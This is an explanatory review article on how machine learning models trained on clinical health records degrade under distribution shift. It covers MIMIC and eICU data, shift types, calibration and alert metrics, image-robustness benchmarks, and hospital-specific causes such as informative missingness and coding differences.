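# Out-of-distribution robustness of machine learning on tabular and sequential clinical data

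## Clinical records, prediction models and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working on data that differ from its training data. It matters in medicine because hospitals use models to predict which patients will die, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or return soon after discharge, and some already use them for sepsis alerts on their wards. These models learn from electronic health records (EHRs), which contain patients' demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs, procedures and notes, most of them with times. A model trained on records from particular hospitals and years is then used on patients from later years, and often from other hospitals.

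A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Researchers treat a hospital, a region or a span of years as an environment, meaning a source of data with a single distribution. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. Clinical data can be tabular, with one row per patient or stay and one column per variable, or sequential, with measurements and events kept in time order, often at irregular intervals. The same hospital stay can be represented in either form.

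### From the bedside to the model

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a public research database built from one hospital's records. A hypothetical 67-year-old woman enters the hospital's intensive care unit (ICU) in Boston with pneumonia. A monitor shows her heart rate continuously, and at ten o'clock a nurse confirms a reading of 112 beats per minute in the unit's information system. In MIMIC-IV, that reading becomes a single row in a table of charted events. The row contains identifiers for the patient and the stay, a numeric code that a dictionary table translates as "heart rate", the value, the time the measurement applies to, and the time staff validated it. Her blood tests go into another table, and her antibiotic infusion goes into a third, with a start, an end, a rate and an amount. After she leaves,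 trained coders read the signed notes and add diagnosis codes for billing, so a model that makes its prediction on her second day cannot use those codes.

MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, contains an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*).

In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) published a method for preparing these rows that several other teams have reused. For the tabular form, they take 17 variables over the first 48 hours and divide that period into seven overlapping windows: the whole period, and its first and last 10, 25 and 50 percent. For each variable in each window, they compute the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of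 measurements. The woman's two days thus become one row with 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 columns.

For the sequential form, they divide the same period into hours and keep the last value of each variable in each hour. If nurses take her temperature in hours 3 and 7, hours 4 to 6 repeat the value from hour 3. A variable with no earlier value gets a preset normal one. A parallel series of zeros and ones, called the mask, marks which values were measured and which were filled in. Her stay becomes 48 vectors of 76 numbers. The mask and the measurement counts are included because clinicians decide what to measure, so whether a test was done carries information, a property called informative missingness.

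The most common task is to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Harutyunyan and colleagues use 48 hours of data and drop all shorter stays, leaving 21,139 stays, 13.2% of which end in death. Most models use only the first 12 to 24 hours. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) uses the first 24 hours and excludes admissions shorter than 30 hours, because without that six-hour gap the inputs could already contain signs of the outcome. These rules determine which patients the model learns from. Training only on stays of 48 hours or more, for example, excludes everyone who died on the first day.

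The definition of a prediction task also determines how rare the outcome is. In a second task, Harutyunyan and colleagues predict at every hour of a stay whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. Death follows within that time in 2.06% of the 3.4 million hourly examples, which makes the outcome six times rarer than in the first task, even though the hospital and database are the same.

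### The public databases

Most of the research uses a handful of public databases, above all these three.

| Database | Hospitals | Years | Stays | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (adults) | 1, in Boston | 2001–2012 | 53,423 | 11.5% |
| MIMIC-IV, version 2.2 | the same one | 2008–2019 | 73,181 | 11.6% |
| eICU | 208, across the US | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 9.0% |

MIMIC-IV has grown since: *M3* (2026), a paper on querying clinical databases with language models, gives 94,458 intensive-care stays for the current release.

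A single hospital can contain several environments. In MIMIC-III, hospital mortality ranges from 4.6% among cardiac surgery recovery unit patients to 14.5% among medical ICU patients. The hospital also changed its bedside information system during the period the data cover, and the two systems stored fluid intake so differently that Johnson and colleagues could not merge the data and kept separate tables.

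Change over time is difficult to study in MIMIC-III because the public files do not give the true year of a stay. To protect privacy, each patient's dates are shifted by a random offset into the twenty-second century, although the bedside system that recorded a stay shows roughly whether it came early or late in the years the database covers. MIMIC-IV adds an approximate period for each patient, such as 2011–2013. The two databases overlap between 2008 and 2012, and their patient identifiers do not match. A study that trains on MIMIC-III and tests on MIMIC-IV may therefore have the same patients in both sets, unless it uses the subset of MIMIC-III that Johnson and colleagues released without the overlapping patients.

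The eICU database comes from a telehealth service through which remote staff monitor many ICUs. The Boston hospital did not take part, so eICU is an independent test for a model trained on MIMIC. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes two parallel sources for vital signs. Monitor readings are stored as five-minute medians that no human has checked, and nurses record values in a flowsheet, usually hourly. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any data on drug infusions, and 89% have none on microbiology. An empty infusion field can mean that the patient received no infusion or that the hospital never sent infusion data.

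### Three kinds of shift

Here x denotes the inputs and y the outcome, with y = 1 if the patient dies. A data set follows a joint distribution p(x, y), which can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). Distribution shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. An 80-year-old with a given set of readings has the same risk in both populations, but the training data include few such patients.

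Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome, p(y), changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease may be rarer at the second hospital but present the same way in patients who have it.

Concept shift, which some papers call Y|X shift, is a change in p(y|x). *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which describes a bedside warning system, gives the example of a hospital that intervenes earlier than another, so its patients deteriorate less often from the same physiological state.

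In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) argue that almost every real shift mixes all three types in unknown proportions, and Butler and colleagues think joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. Neither paper offers a count to support this, but *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) points to a plausible mechanism, in which unmeasured factors affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, if a hospital's patients are frailer and nobody records frailty, their recorded inputs will look different, and the same inputs will also mean a higher risk.

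The labels for types of shift are also hard to apply consistently in practice. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) classes the sicker mix of patients admitted during the COVID-19 pandemic as concept drift, though a change in which patients are admitted appears to be a change in p(x).

The label also does not identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different and produce different numbers for the same patient. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and apply importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. Performance barely improves, and the right repair is to calibrate the measurements.

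### Measuring performance

A model of this kind gives each patient a probability. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those probabilities rank patients. It is the chance that a random patient who dies has a higher predicted probability than a random patient who survives. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though the model would then rate patients at extreme risk as safe.

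Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should die. To inspect it, Harutyunyan and colleagues sort patients by predicted risk into ten equal bins and plot the mean prediction in each bin against the share who died. On their mortality task the neural networks looked reasonably calibrated, while logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a plot into one number, the average gap between prediction and observation, with each bin weighted by its share of patients:

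ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |mean predicted risk in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b and n is the total. Because of this weighting, the ECE can be low even when the model is poorly calibrated where errors matter most. Suppose 900 patients have a mean predicted risk of 5% and 4% of them die, while 100 have a mean predicted risk of 40% and 30% of them die. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019, which seems very good, but the model overestimates risk by 10 percentage points for the sickest tenth of patients.

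An alert needs a threshold, above which the model flags the patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who do have the outcome, which for a nurse is the chance that an alert is right. It depends on prevalence, the frequency of the outcome:

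PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A model that predicts death with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 has a positive predictive value of about 37% in a population in which 10% of patients die. If the model is moved to a population in which 2% die, that value falls to about 10%, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

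| Per 1,000 patients | 10% die | 2% die |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 135 | 147 |
| Share of alerts that are right (PPV) | 37% | 10% |

A change of this size is realistic. In MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of intensive-care stays end in death in hospital, against 2.1% of all hospital admissions. (A real move from the ICU to the wards would alter p(x|y) as well.)

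Under a pure label shift, the AUROC does not change, because the distributions of scores among patients who die and among those who survive stay the same. But the staff go from fewer than two false alerts for each correct one to more than nine. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, rises slightly, from 84.5% to 84.9%. This matters for reading benchmarks, because Gardner and colleagues define the shift gap as accuracy on OOD test data minus accuracy on ID test data, and by that measure this model has improved.

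The model also becomes miscalibrated. By Bayes' rule, the drop in mortality from 10% to 2% multiplies every patient's true odds of death by (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18. If the model assigns a risk of 30% to a group of patients, and this is correct in the first population, only about 7% of such patients die in the second. Label shift therefore changes p(y|x) too, and someone who compared only predicted and observed risks could mistake it for concept shift.

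Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. No single metric detects both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUROC with a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks in each outcome group and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs missed cases against false alarms. They advise against the area under the precision-recall curve, which Harutyunyan and colleagues and many others report for rare outcomes. This area depends on prevalence, so it can be lower at a second hospital merely because fewer patients die there.

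### Four different tasks

"Robustness" covers several problems that need different data and tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large pretrained models, treats generalization, detection and adaptation separately. Hospitals that run a model for years also have to monitor it.

Training a model that still performs well after a shift is the most ambitious of these. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled training data. Domain generalization instead uses information about which environment each record came from to try to train a model that does well in a new environment, without any data from it. The natural test is to hold out whole hospitals or years.

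OOD detection flags individual inputs that do not resemble the training data, such as a child's record sent to a model for adults, so that a clinician can disregard the prediction. Even accurate detection does not make the model itself more robust. Avati and colleagues also require the model's confidence to fall where its predictions get worse.

Monitoring is meant to detect changes in the patient population. If the average age of admitted patients rises from 62 to 68, a detector that looks for unusual individuals may miss the shift, because no single patient need look unusual. Conversely, one very unusual patient is little evidence that the population has changed. The hard part of monitoring is separating harmful shifts from harmless ones, often before the outcomes are known. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) address this problem for clinical models in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful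 Data Shifts*.

Adaptation changes a model after it moves to a new setting. Domain adaptation uses labelled or unlabelled data from that setting, while test-time adaptation uses the unlabelled cases that arrive during use. In the worked example, subtracting 1.69 from every patient's log-odds is enough to restore calibration at 2% prevalence without changing how the model ranks patients, because only the prevalence changed. If the second hospital also treats patients earlier or uses different monitors, the same subtraction can correct the average risk but leave predictions wrong for some groups of patients.

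## What experiments on images found about robustness

Clinical researchers took most of their test designs and measures for robustness from image classification. The standard data set in that field is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes such as toucan and pelican. A model names the class of each photograph, and its score is the share it gets right. The experiments below used classifiers from about 2012 to 2021, which are weak by present standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

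### Corrupted photographs

The simplest way to make OOD data is to damage ID data. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation. They used five levels of severity for each, which produced 75 altered versions of the validation set, and named the result ImageNet-C. They discouraged training on the same corruptions because earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur still fails on others.

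Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and average the result over the 15 corruptions. On this scale ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7%, which means roughly three errors for every four of AlexNet's. But ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption adds, summed over severities s:

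relative corruption error = Σ (E_s − E_clean) / Σ (E_s of AlexNet − E_clean of AlexNet)

ResNet-50 averages 105% on this measure, meaning that corruption added slightly more errors to it than to the older network. Nearly all of its apparent gain in robustness came from better ordinary accuracy. Some larger networks did improve on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, scored 62.2% on the first and 80.1% on the second.

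ImageNet-C applies one synthetic corruption, such as snow, to each image and leaves the label unchanged, so if performance drops, the corruption must be the cause. Real shifts may not resemble these synthetic corruptions.

### A second test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set meant to match the original as closely as possible. They took pictures from the same photo site and a similar upload period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2, than on the original test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

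Chance cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, even though researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for almost a decade. It should have hurt the later, more heavily tuned models most, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost exactly their original scores.

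Much of the drop turned out to be a measurement artefact. Recht and colleagues had controlled for selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accept an image as an example of its class. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured those frequencies again and corrected a statistical bias in the procedure. After the correction, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a careful attempt to reproduce a data set can therefore create a shift, and the way investigators select the new cases can account for much of what looks like a failure of the model.

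### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether other shifts produce the regular pattern seen on ImageNetV2, using more than 3,000 models and several pairs of data sets. They plotted each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Because a straight line on ordinary axes would eventually exceed 100% accuracy, they stretched both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test set and 67.0% on ImageNetV2, which places it at (0.78, 0.44).

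On these axes the models fall almost exactly on a straight line below the diagonal. The line explains 99.6% of the variance for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fall on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or adding training data from the same source moves it along the line but not above it.

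Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of why this might happen. There are two classes, and the inputs of each follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier whose weights are independent of that direction,

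Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% gets about 88%. The conversion is the same for every classifier, so all of them lie on one line. The approximation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Compared with the 100,000 inputs that Miller and colleagues simulate, the error would be about twelve times larger for a table with 714 columns, like the one in the worked example of a hospital stay. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect a tight line there, although Gardner and colleagues did find a linear trend on tables.

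The line also provides a baseline for judging robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it started from a higher accuracy and lost much more. They fit a curve β to ordinary models and define effective robustness as a model's vertical distance from it:

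ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their results predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 66.7% for ResNet-152. The model's measured accuracy was 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, which is within sampling error.

A method can raise effective robustness (ρ) while making the model less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to fool a classifier. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. A useful method has to raise both effective robustness and OOD accuracy.

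Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural, which used unmodified photographs. Robustness to one kind was a weak predictor of robustness to the other. Across the models with special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. This is a reason to be wary of testing a clinical model only by adding noise to its inputs.

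### Real environments

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets, six of them made up of images, with real environments such as hospitals, cameras, regions and years. Ordinary training produced a clear shift gap on all ten. Four examples follow. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

| Data set | What changes | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
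| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Camera location | F1, averaged over species | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Camelyon17 is the closest of these to the clinical problem. It contains 455,954 images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the model must decide whether a patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the model isn't trained on any slides from the test hospital. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, so the fall from 93.2% to 70.3% removes more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

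These gaps do not show how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues looked for data sets with large drops and left out others in which a real shift made little difference. A gap can also arise because the new cases are harder for any model. Checking for this requires a comparison model trained with data from the test environment. Koh and colleagues trained such models for RxRx1 and FMoW, but the ID figure for Camelyon17 comes from the training hospitals, so part of that gap may reflect a more difficult hospital. They made a similar check with data on police stops in New York, where performance differed widely between locations. The differences persisted when they trained models specifically on the locations with the worst results. The likely cause was noisy data, which a method for handling distribution shift would not fix.

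### Where the line fails

The linear relation does not hold on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. They suspect that similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital contributes to it, since a test set full of near-copies contains less independent information than one of the same size with unrelated patches. The spread grew when they imitated this similarity with other images.

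When models' ID and OOD performance fall close to a line, choosing a model for a new environment is easy, because the best model on ID data is also the best on OOD data. With as much scatter as on Camelyon17, a hospital that picked the model with the best internal results could end up with one that does no better than chance on OOD data.

Noise can also weaken the relation. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength to every pixel of the small images in the CIFAR-10 data set, the line explained only 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, the line explained 93%, which agrees with their theory.

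ID and OOD accuracy can even be negatively correlated. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed on synthetic and real data that this can happen when noisy data is combined with nuisance features. They also proved a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Intuitively, a model can fit wrong labels by using irrelevant inputs, which does little harm to its accuracy until those inputs change in a new environment. Health records plausibly have both problems, since many columns are irrelevant and outcomes come from imperfect diagnosis codes, though death is a less noisy label than sepsis.

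### Training methods and how to choose between them

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, usually reporting gains over ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reran eight of them and ERM under identical conditions on seven image data sets. Its test suite, DomainBed, holds out each environment in turn, tries 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and repeats everything three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

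With a larger network, careful tuning and augmented training images, ERM beat the best published results on all four data sets where the two were compared. On Office-Home, which contains drawings and photographs of everyday objects, it reached 67.5% accuracy, against a previous best of 65.5%. Many of the earlier gains had apparently depended on a weak baseline. When all methods were tested under the same conditions, none beat ERM's average by more than one point.

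The comparison depends heavily on model selection. Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that someone has to choose without data from the environment where the model will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them. In the table, CORAL and MMD are methods that push the network's internal features towards the same distribution in every environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

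| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, average of seven data sets | Best other method | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Cases from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

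Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour helps to predict the label, but the relation between colour and label differs between environments. Models that use colour score better on held-out cases from the training environments, so a researcher who used those cases to choose between versions of IRM would discard one that had learned to ignore colour. A researcher who uses the test environment to choose keeps that version and reports an 11.7-point lead over ERM, although both ran the same IRM algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalization method as incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

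Studies disagree on how best to select a model without using data from the test environment. In DomainBed, validating on held-out cases from the training environments worked better than validating on held-out environments. Koh and colleagues found the reverse or no difference on WILDS, possibly because many of its data sets have far more environments than those in DomainBed.

Both benchmarks found no consistent gain over ERM. At the new Camelyon17 hospital, ERM reached 70.3% accuracy, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, though repeated runs of each method varied so much (standard deviations of 6 to 8 points) that the order is uncertain. The one clear success in WILDS was on toxic online comments, where the aim was to do well on the worst-served demographic group. Group DRO, which minimizes the error of the worst group during training, raised accuracy for that group from 56.0% to 70.0%. But the training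 data included examples from every group, which is not possible for an unseen hospital. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) also found no consistent gain over ERM on chest X-rays.

### Augmentation and pretraining

Data augmentation, one of two simpler measures that helped, trains a model on altered copies of its images under the original labels. Adding ImageNet pictures redrawn in other artistic styles to ResNet-50's training data reduced its error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3% of AlexNet's. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for a combination of two augmentation methods on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. But they saw little or no benefit from such techniques on ImageNetV2.

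Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain the uneven results by treating augmentation as a way to remove features. Each alteration trains the model to ignore whatever it changes, so it helps if the environments differ in that same feature. This explanation fits Camelyon17, where hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation on this dataset reduced the spread in OOD accuracy but did not eliminate it.

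The other measure is pretraining on large and diverse data. Taori and colleagues found that more diverse training data was the only intervention they tested that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R but were small on ImageNetV2, where pretraining on a billion Instagram images added 1.5 points.

Researchers disagree about why extra training data can improve robustness. Quantity alone is a poor explanation, because one network trained on 300 million images showed no effective robustness (−0.23 points). Taori and colleagues also cut ImageNet to as little as 1/32 of its size, which lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. They caution that this experiment could not detect a benefit that begins only with datasets larger than ImageNet.

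The content of the data seems to matter more. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the relation between ID and OOD accuracy for wildlife cameras but not for satellite images. They conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a new camera hangs at a new angle but not when every picture is taken from overhead. They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it, and these lost less accuracy under the shift than models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from patterns that a model learns from its ID training data.

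Pretrained models may do well on shifted images simply because their pretraining data already contain similar ones. A billion pictures from the web may well include sketches and sculptures, in which case ImageNet-R is not strictly OOD for the model. The same problem arises when researchers test a clinical foundation model on a hospital whose records were included in pretraining.

### What the image designs take for granted

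Corruption tests and augmentation both require alterations that are known to preserve the label. Anyone can see that a toucan in the snow is still a toucan, but no one can confirm by looking at a row of laboratory values that a higher potassium leaves the patient's risk of death unchanged.

The designs also rely on a common input format. Software can resize a photograph from any camera to the same grid of pixels, but no comparable step can fill the infusion columns that are empty for some eICU hospitals.

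Labels also have to mean the same thing in every data set. Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets that people had checked for correct labels, and people do about equally well on the old and new ImageNet images, so a perfect classifier would have almost no shift gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their data sets except Colored MNIST, the relation between image and label probably doesn't change with the environment, so there is little concept shift. Where hospitals treat similar patients differently, some of the drop in performance at a second hospital could be unavoidable for any model that uses only the recorded inputs.

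Finally, image researchers can collect more data. Recht and colleagues built a new test set from the same website as the original, whereas privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing records. The number of environments can be a tighter limit than the number of cases. The wildlife data come from 323 camera locations, while Camelyon17 has more than twice as many images from just five hospitals, and its OOD result was measured on only one of them.

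## Why clinical records shift differently from images

Unlike a photograph, which depends on its subject, the light and the camera, a health record depends on the patient's condition and on decisions by staff and software. These include whether to admit the patient, which tests to order, which codes to record, which drugs to start and which definition of the outcome to apply. Such decisions follow local habits and rules, so two hospitals with identical patients can produce different data.

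*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) traces this problem to 1961, when the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, Homer Warner's program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, failed on outside data. A later study with data from three sites attributed the problem to differences in conditional probabilities. Some failures come from avoidable mistakes such as overfitting, but Lasko and colleagues argue that developers should expect a model to do worse at a new site however carefully they train it.

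### Who gets into the data

Admission policy can create relations between variables that don't exist in the general population. Butler and colleagues give the example of severe asthma and heart failure, which they assume to be independent. If 10% of people have each condition and a hospital admits everyone with at least one, then every admitted patient without asthma has heart failure, while only 10% of those with asthma do. A model trained there would predict a lower risk of heart failure for patients with asthma. At a hospital with a more inclusive policy, the relation is weaker or absent. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission can correct this, but it requires data on people the hospital turned away.

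Researchers add a second filter when they require a minimum amount of data per patient, which excludes mostly healthy people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, using a standard grade of physical health. Severely ill patients (grade 4) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (grade 1).

### What a lactate test reveals

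Informative missingness can be strong. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured it in a year of records from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of orders predicted three-year survival more accurately than the results did.

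Such information is useful only while the ordering habits last. Take lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis, and suppose that 10% of patients at each of two hospitals are sick. A selective hospital tests 80% of its sick patients and 10% of its well ones. By Bayes' rule,

p(sick | tested) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

A second hospital routinely tests 90% of patients, whether or not they seem ill. The same calculation there gives 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%, the base rate. A model that used only the mask for this test would have an AUROC of 0.85 at the selective hospital and 0.5 at the routine one, although the patients' physiology is identical.

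Adding the test result doesn't remove the problem. Suppose lactate is high in 60% of sick patients and 20% of well patients at both hospitals. The same result then implies very different risks:

| What the record contains | Share sick, selective hospital | Share sick, routine hospital |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 73% | 25% |
| Normal lactate | 31% | 5% |
| No lactate test | 2% | 10% |

A patient with a normal test result is more likely to be sick than an untested patient at a hospital that tests selectively, but less likely at a hospital that tests routinely.

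Lactate testing has changed in much this way. In October 2015, US hospitals had to start reporting whether they followed a set of steps for treating sepsis, including a lactate test within three hours. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. The share who had a lactate test within a day of arrival rose from 55.1% in late 2013 to 76.7% in late 2017. The median severity score was 4 before and after the rule, and the share who died in hospital or left for a hospice barely changed, from 20.3% to 20.4%. Rhee and colleagues did not run a prediction model, but if testing becomes more common while patients stay equally ill, a test order must become weaker evidence of severe illness.

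*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) shows when such a change is harmless, assuming that the patients and outcomes stay the same and only the pattern of missing values changes. If the model's inputs indicate which values are missing, and the gaps are random or depend only on columns that are always filled in, the change is a covariate shift, meaning that p(y|x) stays the same. This would hold if doctors ordered lactate based only on the recorded temperature and blood pressure. It fails in the example because doctors' decisions to order the test depend on the illness itself, or on an impression of it that no column records.

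### Codes, treatments and definitions

A missing entry can also look like a negative one. At one regional healthcare provider, Zhou and colleagues found that only 40.5% of 121,329 adults were recorded as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public data put the true figure for the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably received their injections at pharmacies or mass vaccination sites. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

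Two hospitals can also code the same thing differently, even when both use a standard vocabulary. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (2020) tested a kidney injury model across six sites that had already converted their data to a common format. The sites relied on different glucose tests, which had different codes. All six coded the antibiotic vancomycin at different levels of detail, and only the version used at the training site provided a strong signal for the model.

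Treatment complicates clinical data because doctors choose it in response to the patient's condition. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years and uses donepezil prescriptions as one of its inputs. A prescription signals that severe dementia is near if the clinic prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms, but if the clinic prescribes it at the first signs, the patient may be many years away from severe dementia.

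A well-known pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Researchers disagree about what went wrong. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, treat the problem as a shift in admission policy and argue that a model that included intensive care as an input would have been stable. Lasko and colleagues reply that the developers were asking the wrong question. The developers wanted to know who could safely go home, but every patient in the training data had received hospital care. Adding intensive care as an input might correct the coefficient for asthma, but it can't show what happens to patients without hospital care.

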